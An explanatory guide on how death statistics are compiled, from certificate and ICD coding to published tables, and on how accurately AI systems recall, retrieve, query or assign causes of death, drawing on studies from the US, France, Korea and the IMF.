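# Trusting and checking public-health figures reported by an AI system

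## How a death becomes a published figure

Mortality statistics are counts and rates of deaths, broken down by place, period, age, sex and cause. Governments compile most of them from death certificates, and where certificates are missing, researchers estimate deaths using surveys and models. Health officials use these figures to set budgets, clinicians to judge how dangerous a condition is, and relief workers to plan the size of a response. Any of them can now ask an AI system for a figure instead of looking it up in a statistical table.

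The operator is the person who receives a death figure from the AI system and acts on it or passes it on. Whether the operator should trust the figure depends on both the AI system and the official record behind it, which is a figure or register that a body such as a civil registry or statistical office has a legal duty to keep. Many of the possible errors in a death figure occur before any AI system handles it.

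### From certificate to table

In an invented US case, a woman of 81 with diabetes has a stroke, catches pneumonia in hospital and dies. A certifier (a physician, coroner or medical examiner) fills in the medical part of her death certificate. The immediate cause, pneumonia, goes on line (a) of Part I, and the stroke that led to it goes below, on line (b). Diabetes goes in Part II, which is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not part of that chain. The lowest line used in Part I should hold the underlying cause of death, which *Instructions for Classifying the Underlying Cause of Death, 2026* (National Center for Health Statistics [NCHS], 2026) defines as the disease or injury that started the train of events leading to death. NCHS, the part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that compiles US death statistics, counts each death once in its main tables,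 under the underlying cause. It therefore counts hers as a stroke death, and not as a diabetes death, in the list of leading causes.

If the certifier writes only "pneumonia", the death is counted as a pneumonia death. If the certifier writes only "cardiac arrest", the record gives a mechanism of dying but no disease. *Death registration and certification in Ghana* lists this among the major errors that most studies recognise. Such errors are common. *Death Certification Errors and the Effect on Mortality Statistics* compares 601 Vermont certificates with mock certificates for the same deaths. Of the originals, 51% had major errors, and the underlying-cause code differed between the two versions in 348 cases. Major errors were more common for hospital deaths (59%) than for deaths at home (39%). At one teaching hospital in North India, staff had filled in only 119 of 1,147 certificates correctly,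 according to *The Final Diagnosis*. One state and one hospital do not give a national error rate, but they show that a figure can match the register exactly and still misstate what people died of.

The state's vital records office registers the death certificate and sends the data to NCHS. In the United States, the main problem at this step is mostly delay. A suspected overdose needs toxicology and a suspicious death needs an autopsy, and about 5% of records first reach NCHS with the cause still pending, according to its *Quarterly Provisional Estimates for Selected Indicators of Mortality, 2022–Quarter 4, 2023*. Until the cause is determined, such a death may be coded as R99, which covers unknown causes, according to CDC's *Mortality technical notes*. In a country with a weak registry, the death may never be recorded.

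Coders then translate the certifier's words into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. In ICD-10, the tenth revision, an unspecified stroke is I64 and pneumonia is J18. International rules determine which of the coded conditions is the underlying cause. If the certifier put the conditions in the wrong order, the selected cause can differ from the one on the lowest line.

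Software codes most death certificates in the United States. *MedCoder*, an entry in the US health department's (HHS) inventory of AI uses, describes a system that has coded certificates since June 2022 and passes complex or frequently miscoded causes to people. HHS says the system raised the share of deaths that can be coded automatically and accurately from 70–75% to over 85%. According to CDC, its machine-learning part draws on deaths coded in earlier years and focuses mainly on frequent causes. Official US causes of death therefore often already come partly from an AI system.

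National totals can change depending on whether people or software code the causes of death. *Automated mortality coding for improved health policy in the Philippines* reports that manual coding attributed 50,710 Philippine deaths in 2017 to pneumonia, while the Iris coding software attributed 47,590. For unspecified stroke, the manual count was lower, at 18,355 compared with 19,848 from Iris. Coding practice also differs between countries. Lee and Im (2025), in *Machine learning for automated cause-of-death classification from 2021 to 2022 in Korea*, describe a further stage at Statistics Korea, where coders revise the cause using 22 kinds of administrative records, including insurance data, cancer registries and police investigations. The final cause recorded in Korea can therefore rest on evidence that is not on the death certificate.

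NCHS deliberately withholds some death counts from its tables. According to *NCHS Mortality Data*, documentation from Delphi, a group that redistributes the figures, NCHS blanks out a jurisdiction's weekly counts between 1 and 9 to protect privacy, and also withholds weeks with less than half the expected deaths. If ten jurisdictions each have five deaths from some cause in a week, the table shows ten blanks, and a person or machine that adds up the column gets zero instead of 50.

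After a figure is published, other organizations copy it, adjust it and put new dates on it. Our World in Data's *Share of deaths for which the cause is registered* (2026) is marked "last updated" May 2026, but its data end in 2017. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) mixes primary data, which WHO presents more or less as countries report them, with "comparable estimates", which it adjusts or models to make countries comparable. WHO warns that its values may differ from a country's official statistics, and that a change between two editions may not reflect a real trend.

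### What the number is a number of

A count is a tally of records, while an estimate is a calculation that can include deaths with no record. If a district's register lists 900 deaths and a survey suggests that it misses one in ten, the count is 900 and the estimate is 1,000. Estimates are sometimes labeled as counts. For drug overdoses, CDC publishes "predicted counts" beside the provisional ones, and CDC's *Understanding Death Data* (2019) explains that these are estimates of the final total.

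The number of deaths and the death rate can move differently. *Provisional Data* (Tsai, 2026) reports 3,094,593 US deaths in 2025 and a rate of 689.2 per 100,000, a record low and 4.6% below the 2024 rate. The number of deaths had hardly changed, since McPhillips, reporting for CNN, put the 2024 total at nearly 3.1 million. The rate is age-adjusted. NCHS weights each age group's death rate by a fixed standard population so that the overall rate does not rise merely because the population is ageing. Dividing the 2025 deaths by this rate would imply a population of 449 million, over 100 million too many. An AI system that multiplies the rate by the real population will greatly underestimate the number of deaths.

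The denominator is the number that deaths are divided by, usually a population or a number of births. Suppose 12 women in a province die of causes related to pregnancy. Dividing by the province's 20,000 births gives 60 deaths per 100,000 births, while dividing by its 100,000 women of childbearing age gives 12 deaths per 100,000 women. Both are legitimate rates of maternal death, so readers can't interpret a reply that gives "60" or "12" without the denominator.

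Registration completeness is the share of all deaths that enter the civil register. If 600 of 1,000 deaths are registered, completeness is 60%. WHO separates completeness from coverage in its Mortality Database because some countries register deaths only in certain regions. If 400 of a country's 1,000 deaths occur in those regions and all 400 are registered, completeness there is 100% and national coverage is 40%. Dividing the 400 deaths by the national population would give a death rate less than half the true one.

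A provisional figure is a published count that will change as late or corrected records arrive. Final data are published after the statistical office has received and reviewed all the records. A statistic's vintage is its version on a given date. In *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death*, Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen (2025) measured how quickly successive vintages become complete by comparing weekly snapshots of the US database with the final file for 2023.

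| Weeks after death | All causes | Suicide | Homicide | Drug overdose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 85.3% | 33.4% | 21.6% | 3.0% |
| 8 | 97.3% | 77.6% | 72.6% | 26.1% |
| 16 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

If 1,000 people died in a given week, the data available two weeks later would show about 536 of those deaths, rising to 853 at four weeks and 973 at eight. Overdose deaths take much longer to appear, and the data on them did not pass 95% completeness until week 33. If 1,000 people died of overdoses in every period, the records would show only 261 of a period's deaths after eight weeks, and a system that read the newest row as final would report a collapse in overdose deaths. Cisewski and colleagues warn of this mistake.

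Some provisional figures are therefore likely to change much more than others. *CDC finds 4% drop in US death rate in 2024* (Kekatos and Gupta, 2025) reported a provisional rate of 722 per 100,000, and the final rate in CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026) was 722.1. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports that the provisional total for 2025 is already based on 99.9% of that year's records.

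### How much of the world is on record

The United States is a favourable case. WHO estimates that about 61 million people died worldwide in 2023. Countries reported around 21 million of those deaths to WHO with any cause, and about 15 million with a detailed ICD code. Excluding codes too vague to use, such as heart failure with no underlying disease recorded, leaves about 12 million, or one death in five. These totals are partly projections, because WHO extended earlier trends to 2023 for countries whose reports lagged.

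The gaps vary with income and region. Over 2019–2023, 91% of high-income countries sent WHO cause-of-death data, compared with 8% of low-income ones. The countries that register at least 95% of deaths are mainly in the Americas and Europe, while many in WHO's African and South-East Asia regions register fewer than 60% or have no recent data. WHO rates the cause-of-death data of 64 of its 194 member states as high quality, including 35 of the 53 states in the European Region and one of the 47 in the African Region. Reporting is also slow, and only 18% of member states had reported their 2024 deaths by the end of 2025. By then, 32% had never reported causes of death.

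A country can register every death and still lack a usable cause for many of them. In high-income countries, the share of deaths with an ill-defined or unspecified code has been about 15% since 2000. WHO attributes this largely to old people dying with several diseases at once. WHO captures both unregistered deaths and vague codes in a measure called usability, the share of all deaths that a country registers with a meaningful cause. If a country registers 90% of deaths and a fifth of those have vague codes, its usability is 72%.

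Where death registers are weak, governments and agencies use household surveys, registration in sample areas and verbal autopsy. In a verbal autopsy, the cause of a death that no doctor certified is inferred from an interview with relatives. These sources provide data only periodically, and recent funding cuts have disrupted major survey programmes. When an operator asks how many people died of a given disease in a low-income country, the answer is probably an estimate, whatever its source, because most such countries have no complete count.

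### Three routes to a figure

An AI system can repeat a published figure from a page it has just retrieved or from its training data. It can also pick an outdated version, the wrong row, or a rate instead of a count, or produce a figure that no one ever published. Readers can check the figure against the original table.

An AI system can also derive a figure from individual records. It reads each death certificate in a file, assigns a cause and adds up the results. Lee and Im built such a system by training a Korean medical language model on certificates from 2021 and testing it on those from 2022. There may be no published total for the same set of records, so checking the figure means going back to the records. The records the system lacked also matter, because a model that reads only certificates cannot reproduce corrections that Korean coders make from insurance or police files.

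An AI system can also estimate deaths that nobody has counted, as when a relief worker asks for the toll of an earthquake on its second day. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many people were present and how many of them were likely to die, and at that point there is no true total to check it against. WHO also produces some of its comparable estimates for countries with no underlying primary data, and it estimates that deaths above the expected number during the COVID-19 pandemic were about three times the reported COVID-19 deaths. A modelled figure is no worse for coming from an AI system, provided the operator can see that it is modelled and on what basis.

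A system may also combine routes, for example by looking up a count, dividing it by a population figure from another source and projecting the result forward a year. "About 4,200 deaths" reads the same whichever route produced it, so the operator has to ask where the figure came from.

A reported figure raises three separate questions. The first is whether it matches the published figure, which anyone with the source, the table and the vintage can settle in minutes. The second is whether the published figure is right. To judge that, the operator needs to know about completeness, certification and coding, and ideally has an independent source, one whose errors do not come from the same data, method or institution. The third is whether the figure answers the question asked, which depends on definitions. A reply can pass the first two tests and still fail this one. Suppose a county official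 planning mortuary space asks whether fewer Americans died in 2025 than in 2024, and the system answers that the death rate fell 4.6% to a record low. That is the published figure, and with 99.9% of records in, it is very probably right. But the official asked about the number of deaths, which was about 3.1 million in both years.

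## When the AI repeats a published statistic

A county health official asks an AI system, "What was the death rate from diabetes here in 2024?" The question has at least eight correct answers. The rate can count only deaths with diabetes as the underlying cause, or it can count every death whose certificate mentions diabetes, which gives a higher figure. Either rate can be crude (deaths divided by population) or age-adjusted, and can be based on provisional or final data. The official specified none of this, so the AI system has to choose, and its reply may not mention the choice.

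Economic statistics have the same problem. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a presentation from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), lists 20 data providers and 11 data series that could fit a request for growth and inflation figures. Several tests of chatbots on official figures come from economics, but they are relevant to death figures because the task is much the same. The chatbot must find the right series, year and vintage, and copy the number correctly.

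A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. A chatbot built on one can get a figure in four ways, each with its own typical errors.

| Route | What happens | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model generates a likely-looking number from patterns in its training text | A number that nobody published, a blend of vintages, a neighbouring year |
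| Web search | A search engine finds pages and the model takes a number from one of them | A superseded figure, an outdated copy, the wrong year or denominator |
| Uploaded document | Software passes the document's text to the model, which picks out a number | The wrong row or column, or a remembered number in place of the printed one |
| Database query | The model writes a query and the database returns the stored value | A genuine value from the wrong series, place or year |

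### A test on health indicators

The choice of route can matter more than anything else. The test closest to the official's question is *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, a May 2026 pilot study by the U.S. Digital Corps, a US government fellowship for technologists. The fellows asked chatbots about two federal datasets. CDC PLACES publishes modelled estimates of how common chronic diseases and health habits are in US counties, towns and neighbourhoods, and USASpending covers federal spending. According to FedScoop, a news site on government technology, ChatGPT and Gemini at first answered 2.1% of the PLACES questions correctly and none of the USASpending ones.

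The fellows then gave the models access to the data through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a standard way to connect a model to outside software, so the model can retrieve data instead of generating it. Accuracy rose to 95% across both datasets. The fellows tested one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 (released in 2025), ten times on each PLACES prompt. Its retrieval was nearly perfect with the connection.

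This result deserves more weight than the others in this section because it concerns health figures and fairly recent models. But it probably overstates how badly a chatbot would do on a national death total. PLACES contains a huge number of local estimates that people rarely write about, so a model is unlikely to have learned any one of them. The figures are also rates of illness and behaviour, not counts of deaths.

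The study's announcement contains a small error of a kind operators should watch for. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) wrote in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* that the servers improved accuracy "by 95%", but FedScoop wrote that accuracy rose to 95%. Taken literally, a 95% improvement on 2.1% would give about 4%. An AI system could repeat the announcement's wording faithfully and still mislead the reader.

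Chatbots do much better on general medical facts. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) gave four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination from a government information website. Scores in the March 2026 test ranged from 86% for ChatGPT to 98% for Gemini, but the correct answer was always among the options. A clinician who has found a chatbot reliable on questions like these has learned little about how it handles a county's death rate.

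### Recalling a figure from memory

A model generates its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next token is, and the software picks one, favouring the more probable. If thousands of training documents give the same death total, the correct digits will be very probable. If only one document gives it, the model will still generate digits that look just as precise, but they are more likely to be wrong. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall improves with the size of the model and with how often the topic appears in the training data, so an operator has some reason to trust a recalled national total more than a recalled rate for a rare disease in one district.

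An older test shows a similar pattern in disease statistics. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google Bard with 21 questions about how common four diseases were in the United States before 2021. Two of the diseases were common (hypertension and diabetes) and two were rare (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or ALS, and laryngeal cancer). The researchers asked each question on two different dates in late 2023, in a new chat each time. They accepted any answer within 10% of the figure in government statistics or published studies.

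ChatGPT-4 was accurate in 76.2% of responses, Bard in 50.0% and ChatGPT-3.5 in 45.2%. ChatGPT-3.5 was accurate in 72.7% of responses on common diseases but only 15.0% of those on rare ones. The gap was much smaller for ChatGPT-4 (81.8% versus 70.0%) and could easily be due to chance.

These scores treat a refusal to answer as a failure, but a wrong number is usually worse for an operator than no number. Separating the two changes the comparison:

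| Chatbot | Accurate | Wrong | No answer | Accurate, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 32 | 9 | 1 | 78% |
| Google Bard | 21 | 15 | 6 | 58% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 19 | 7 | 16 | 73% |

ChatGPT-3.5 had the lowest score but gave the fewest wrong figures, because it declined to answer more than a third of the time. When it did give a figure, it was almost as reliable as ChatGPT-4.

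The 10% margin is also too wide for many uses of mortality data. If a system gave the 2024 US death rate as the 2025 rate, the answer would be less than 5% off and would pass under Zhu and colleagues' rule, even though it would miss the entire fall to a record low.

All three chatbots are obsolete, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but newer systems may still make the same type of error. For 6 of the 21 questions, ChatGPT-4 failed to give consistent answers on the two dates, even with the 10% margin. An operator who asks twice and gets two different figures therefore has good reason to distrust both. Getting the same figure twice is weaker evidence for trusting it, since a model can repeat an error.

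Recalled figures can also mix original and revised versions of a statistic. In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for quarterly US economic figures going back to the 1940s, without giving it web access. They repeated each query ten times and averaged the answers. The model recalled unemployment and consumer price inflation fairly accurately across the whole period. It did much worse on economic growth and industrial production, which swing more from quarter to quarter, and missed many of the short swings.

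Crane and colleagues compared the model's answers about economic growth with the first figure published for each quarter and with later revisions. The answers mixed the two, whichever one the prompt asked for. They attribute this to training text, which often doesn't make clear when it was written or which version of a figure it refers to. Suppose a health department first reports 300 overdose deaths for a quarter and later revises the total to 400. A model that has learned from both reports might answer 350, a figure the department never published. Overdose figures are especially prone to this error because early counts are so incomplete.

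The researchers also found suggestive evidence that figures for later quarters influenced the model's answer for an earlier quarter. If the same happens with death figures, a model will tend to understate deaths in a single bad year, such as one with a severe heatwave, which is often the year an official is asking about. The figures for the ordinary years around it would pull the answer down.

Crane and colleagues also asked the model for figures up to 2027, although its training data ended in 2024. It supplied forecasts, partly because the researchers had told it always to answer and never to give a range, after their early prompts produced many ranges and many failures to answer. An operator who insists on a single number may likewise get a forecast that looks like a statistic when the model would otherwise have answered "I don't know."

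In this test, setting the model's "temperature" to zero did not make its answers repeatable, although people sometimes assume it does. Temperature is a setting that developers can lower to reduce how much chance enters the choice of tokens. The growth estimates for the same quarter varied almost as much at zero as at the default setting, with average standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.79.

### Searching the web

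When a chatbot searches the web, it turns the question into search terms, and a search engine returns a list of pages. Software then gives extracts from those pages to the model, which uses them to write a reply. The reply can therefore include figures newer than the training data, and the operator can usually open a link to the source.

The figure is then only as current as the page. A news story about a provisional death count stays online after the statistical office has revised the count. A page can also carry a recent date above old data, as the Our World in Data page does. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, warns that a figure can lose its reference period, revision footnote or notes on method when it passes through an AI system. Without them, the operator can't tell whether "the latest death rate" is from last year or ten years ago.

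Withdrawn information can circulate in the same way. The OECD cites a 2025 experiment in which Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles, 30 times each. ChatGPT did not mention a retraction in any of the 6,510 assessments. The experiment covered journal articles, not statistical tables, but the OECD suggests that a discontinued or superseded series could similarly keep its original authority. An operator should not assume that a chatbot will mention a correction if there is one.

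Web access did not guarantee accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' test either. ChatGPT-4 was more accurate than Bard, although Bard could use live information from the internet and both versions of ChatGPT relied on training data. Only 10 of the 109 references that Bard supplied contained the information needed for a correct answer. Of the 65 distinct references among the 109, 44 were real and accurate, 7 had wrong details, 5 were too incomplete to find and 9 did not exist. One invented reference, to an article on ALS, had a real journal, volume and issue, but its page numbers did not exist and its permanent link led to an unrelated article.

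ChatGPT-4 invented no references, but only 27 of the 52 it gave were relevant. So even when a link works, the operator still has to find the number on the page. For instance, when the researchers asked how common hypertension was in 2019, Bard cited a real Mayo Clinic page about high blood pressure that did not answer the question.

A model can also misreport a real publication. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a test in which GPT and Gemini drafted updates to a guideline on a rare lymphoma. The drafts looked plausible, but reviewers found that GPT had taken the wrong data from studies 15 times and had invented 12 studies. When the drafts gave a specific study result, Gemini was correct in 20 of 23 cases and GPT in 16 of 26. These were clinical results, not population statistics, but a model can miscopy a death rate from a table just as easily.

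### Reading an uploaded document

Uploading the official report should settle which source the AI uses, but the AI can still misread the report's tables. The software extracts the report's text and passes all of it, or only the parts that seem relevant, to the model. Extraction often loses a table's layout, so the model has to infer which row and column each number belongs to. A mistake can lead it to report one country's deaths as another's.

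An AI system can misreport a statistic even when the passage it is copying from is correct. According to *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a model may cite the right dataset but give the wrong figure. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately altered a drug dose in the text they gave to a model, and the model sometimes "corrected" the dose to a different value. Something similar could happen with a surprising but genuine death rate, because the model's training makes the usual value more probable than the printed one.

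The IMF ran the best-known test of this route. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth rates for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. The table was to cover 2018 to 2025 and take its data from the latest issue of the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's main forecasting report. They entered the same prompt 25 times. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the results:

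| How the team entered the prompt | Times entered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

Neither the IMF's summary nor the blog gives the version of ChatGPT or the rule for scoring an answer as correct. The team must have given credit for parts of a table, because ten replies each marked simply right or wrong could have scored 30% or 40%, but not 34%. They may have scored each of the table's 56 numbers (seven countries over eight years). If so, about five in six of the numbers from separate conversations were wrong.

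The low scores are more informative than the differences between the three conditions. The model can see and repeat its earlier answers within a conversation, so its replies are not independent, and a few good tables at the start could have raised the average. Five attempts are also too few to show that loading the report made the results worse. The test does show that loading the report did not fix the problem, at least for this prompt. The data were economic, and a newer model might do better.

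By contrast, when Zhu and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 reference material containing the benchmark figures, its accuracy rose to 89.5%. Differences in method may help explain the two results. Zhu and colleagues had found the right sources themselves, asked for one fact at a time and accepted answers within 10%, whereas the IMF team loaded an entire report and asked for 56 numbers at once. An operator will therefore probably do better by uploading the single table that holds the figure and asking for one number, but an operator who has found that table can also read the figure directly.

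Tebrake and colleagues recommend a related method for the short term. The user starts with a broad request, narrows it to a particular dataset and only then asks for the data. This at least lets the user see and correct the choice of series.

The structure of the source also affects accuracy. The OECD cites research in which retrieval accuracy was 90.7% on well-structured policy text and 85.6% on a less structured collection. A statistical office can therefore reduce errors by publishing better-structured documents, but this alone will not make errors rare enough for medical use.

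Wrong figures of this kind are hard to notice. In one of Tebrake's examples, the AI system returned 117.1 for a measure of government debt. The October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* gave 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The answer matched neither, but it lay between them and would look reasonable to most readers. Tebrake most fears that people will get official data from chatbots because it is easy, and will ignore the disclaimer because the results look plausible. The Market Research Society, a British professional body, also expects users to start ignoring the warnings over time.

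### Letting the model write a query

The IMF's remedy is to take the number out of the model's hands. Its StatGPT system uses a language model to interpret the user's words, and a database to supply the figure. For the county official's question, a system of this design would work roughly as follows:

1. The model identifies what the user wants: a death rate, a cause, a place and a year.
2. It finds a dataset and a series that appear to match.
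3. It writes a structured query, which is a request in the exact terms that the database uses.
4. The software sends the query to the statistical office through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs exchange data.
5. The database returns the stored value, and the system shows it to the user.

The model doesn't predict any digit of the figure, so the IMF can claim that StatGPT retrieves the exact published figure "every time". The 95% in the Digital Corps pilot is consistent with that claim, because a database can return its stored values exactly even when some queries are for the wrong data.

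Getting the query right depends heavily on metadata, the labels and definitions that accompany the data. Verhulst and Zable, discussing the IMF paper for Data Stewards, explain that with poor metadata even a well-designed system can return the wrong series, unit or period. For example, if a user asks about "inflation", the system may pick whichever price index is easiest to access. "Maternal death rate" is just as ambiguous because it has two possible denominators.

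Sometimes the database holds only individual records, and the system has to calculate the figure. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, tested this for Mathematica, a research company that also advises clients on using AI. They set 35 tasks using records from the American Community Survey, a large US household survey. Each person in the file has a weight, which is the number of people they represent in the population. If two respondents have weights of 50 and 150, they represent 200 people, but a system that only counts rows will report two.

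The researchers tested the models under two conditions. In the first, the models had no data and could not run code, so they had to reason their way to a number. Their errors were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion. The researchers came to regard this condition mainly as a check on whether the answers had leaked into the training data. In the second, the models could analyse the records with code and were much more accurate. Their accuracy on descriptive tasks ranged from 75% to 92%, depending on the model.

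Between 8 and 25 of every 100 answers were still wrong, even when the models had the right data. When it could run code, ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal-inference task right but not every population estimate, which is closer to what a health official usually needs. Poorly labelled variables and weak documentation made all the models perform worse. The survey does not record deaths, but mortality files have similar sources of error, such as separate fields for the underlying cause and for the other conditions on the death certificate.

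Another remedy is to check each number after the model has written it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* proposes a protocol in which software verifies the numerical claims in a reply. Such a check can catch a miscopied figure, but it can't establish that the operator wanted that figure.

An invented example shows why this matters. The county official is planning services for people with diabetes and asks, "How many of the people who died here in 2024 had diabetes?" The system writes the query in the middle column:

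| Field | The system's query | The query the official needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Number of deaths | Number of deaths |
| Cause codes | E10–E14 (diabetes) | E10–E14 (diabetes) |
| Position on certificate | Underlying cause | Anywhere |
| Place | County of residence | County of residence |
| Year | 2024 | 2024 |
| Result | 60 | 240 |

The system replies that 60 of them had diabetes. The number is real and matches the official table of diabetes deaths, but it leaves out 180 people whose certificates mention diabetes without giving it as the underlying cause, such as the woman in the earlier example who died after a stroke. Even 240 may be too low, because certifiers sometimes leave diabetes off the certificate. The answer alone gives the official no reason to suspect a problem, but if the system also shows its query, the official can see the words "underlying cause", change that field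 and run the query again.

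## When the AI assigns causes of death

The county official's query relied on cause codes already in a database. An AI system can also assign the codes itself by reading death certificates or interviews with relatives. The operator then receives a mortality table that looks ordinary, but its accuracy depends on how often the system assigns the wrong cause to a death and whether those errors cancel out in the totals.

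### From words to codes

The older way to automate coding combines a dictionary with rules. Iris, the coding software that nearly all EU countries use, looks up each phrase on the certificate in a list of medical terms and replaces it with an ICD code. A component called Muse then applies the international rules to select the underlying cause. Iris may reject a certificate that contains a misspelled or unusual phrase, and a person then has to code it. *Automated coding and selection of causes of death in Peru* (Vargas-Herrera, Miki and colleagues, 2023) reports that Iris selected an underlying cause for 78.8% of the country's 2019 certificates. Most of the rejected certificates contained a term Iris could not code.

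A neural network instead learns from millions of certificates that people or rule-based software have already coded. France uses one for certificates that Iris rejects. Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport de production sur les causes médicales de décès survenus en 2023*, give an example for a woman of about 55, translated here:

| Line of the certificate | Doctor's words | Code |
|---|---|---|
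| 1 | Cardiorespiratory arrest | R09.2 |
| 2 | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | J90 |
| 3 | Lung metastases | C78.0 |
| 4 | Breast cancer | C50.9 |
| Underlying cause | | C50.9 |

Software first joins the lines into one sequence and adds the person's sex, age group, year of death and the apparent circumstances. The network then generates a sequence of codes, much as a chatbot generates words, ending with the underlying cause. A second network chooses from the first one's three most probable underlying causes and the cause that Iris would select from the generated codes.

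Iris rejects the certificates it cannot handle, so the operator can see which ones they are. A neural network can produce a code for almost any text, including text unlike anything in its training data, so the operator gets no such warning unless the developers add a measure of confidence.

In a verbal autopsy, an interviewer asks relatives a standard list of questions about symptoms and usually writes a short account of the illness, so there is no doctor's wording to translate. In *LAVA*, Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) gave this material to GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, along with the dead person's age and sex and a list of permitted causes. They prompted the model to work out a timeline, separate the underlying disease from its complications and compare similar conditions. The prompt described a heart attack, for example, as crushing chest pain and collapse within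 an hour.

After causes are assigned, software counts the deaths from each one. Dividing a cause's count by all deaths gives its share of deaths, called the cause-specific mortality fraction. A Ugandan study, *A comparison of verbal autopsy assignment methods to obtain adult cause-specific mortality*, instead divides only by deaths with an assigned cause. If 80 of 1,000 deaths are from tuberculosis and 200 have no assigned cause, tuberculosis accounts for 10% of deaths by that method and 8% of all deaths.

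### Why one Korean system scored both 95% and 63%

An accuracy score depends on which answers count as correct. Lee and Im used 693,587 Korean death certificates from 2021 and 2022. They built one model to reproduce the provisional underlying cause, which a Statistics Korea program selects from the certificate, and another to reproduce the final cause, which coders decide after consulting administrative records. Both models received only the certificate's text.

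The first model agreed with the provisional cause in 95.35% of cases. The second agreed with the final official cause in 62.65% of 306,898 cases. Much of the difference comes from evidence that the second model never received. If a certificate lists only "head injury" but a police file shows that a car hit the man, the official underlying cause is the road accident, which a model can't identify from the certificate alone. Lee and Im attribute the mismatches mainly to such external causes, a category that covers accidents, violence and suicide.

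The 95.35% measures agreement with another program that works from the same text, so both could repeat a doctor's mistake. The 62.65% combines the effects of the missing evidence with the model's own errors. Neither score measures how often the model correctly identified the cause of death. An operator who wants to know how closely an AI-coded table would match Korea's published one should use the 62.65%.

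Even the 95.35% hides a serious weakness with rare causes. Lee and Im calculated an F1 score for each code, which combines two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of deaths given a code that really belong to it.
- **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of deaths belonging to a code that the model gives that code.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If ten people died of a disease and the model assigns that disease's code to eight deaths, six of them correctly, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.67. An F1 of zero means the model never assigned the code correctly.

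Of the 1,026 codes in the test of provisional causes, 410 had an F1 score of zero and 291 scored 0.9 or more. Overall accuracy stayed high because most deaths belong to common codes. Lee and Im got an average F1 score of 0.95 when they weighted each code by its number of deaths, but 0.50 when they weighted all codes equally. Cholera was among the diseases with too few training examples, so this model would be a poor choice for detecting the first deaths in a cholera outbreak.

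Some errors matter only for certain questions. The model coded diabetic kidney failure as diabetes without complications. That error doesn't change a count of all diabetes deaths, but it lowers a count of deaths from diabetic kidney disease.

### AI-coded deaths in France's official statistics

France has used AI to code some of its official causes of death for 2018, 2019 and every year since 2021. *Grandes causes de mortalité et principales causes associées en France en 2024* (Fouillet, Aubineau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Iris software coded 64% of deaths in the 2024 statistics, people coded 15% and AI coded 21%. AI coded roughly 135,000 of the 641,046 deaths. An operator who checks an AI system against French statistics may therefore be comparing it partly with another AI system.

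The most detailed account of the method covers 2023, when AI coded about 133,000 deaths. In tests, the French system chose the ICD code for the underlying cause that Iris or a human coder would have assigned in 81.8% of cases. Vargas-Herrera and colleagues cite agreement of nearly 80% between human coders in countries that try to recruit and keep skilled coders. Some of the French system's mismatches may therefore be cases on which two human coders would also disagree.

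CépiDc, the French centre that codes the certificates, estimates for each one how likely the network's predicted cause is to match the one that the older method would have given. Staff then code the least certain certificates by hand. In the 2023 round, CépiDc selected about 34,500 certificates this way, aiming for at least 97% precision in every category of a standard European list of causes. This means that at least 97 of every 100 deaths in a category should be ones that the older method would also have put there.

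That 97% covers all deaths in a category, not just those coded by AI, so it is weaker evidence of the AI's accuracy than it seems. Deaths coded by Iris or by people mostly match the older method automatically, because that method used only Iris and people. If AI coded 21% of the deaths in a category and made all the errors, 97% precision overall would mean that about 14% of the AI-coded deaths were wrong. Precision also doesn't show how many deaths that belong in a category were assigned to another one.

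CépiDc staff also re-examined about 8,400 certificates that looked inconsistent or concerned important causes. They changed the underlying cause for 32% of those coded by AI, 39% of those coded by Iris and 22% of those coded by hand. Staff chose the certificates most likely to need attention, so these rates don't apply to all certificates, but they do show that all three methods produced errors. For example, Iris can misread the French word "sur" ("on") as meaning that one condition caused another.

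### How errors cancel in totals

A health official usually needs to know how many people died of a disease, not which people. The total can be right even if many individual codes are wrong. If a system codes 10 strokes as heart attacks and 10 heart attacks as strokes, it makes 20 errors but gets both totals right.

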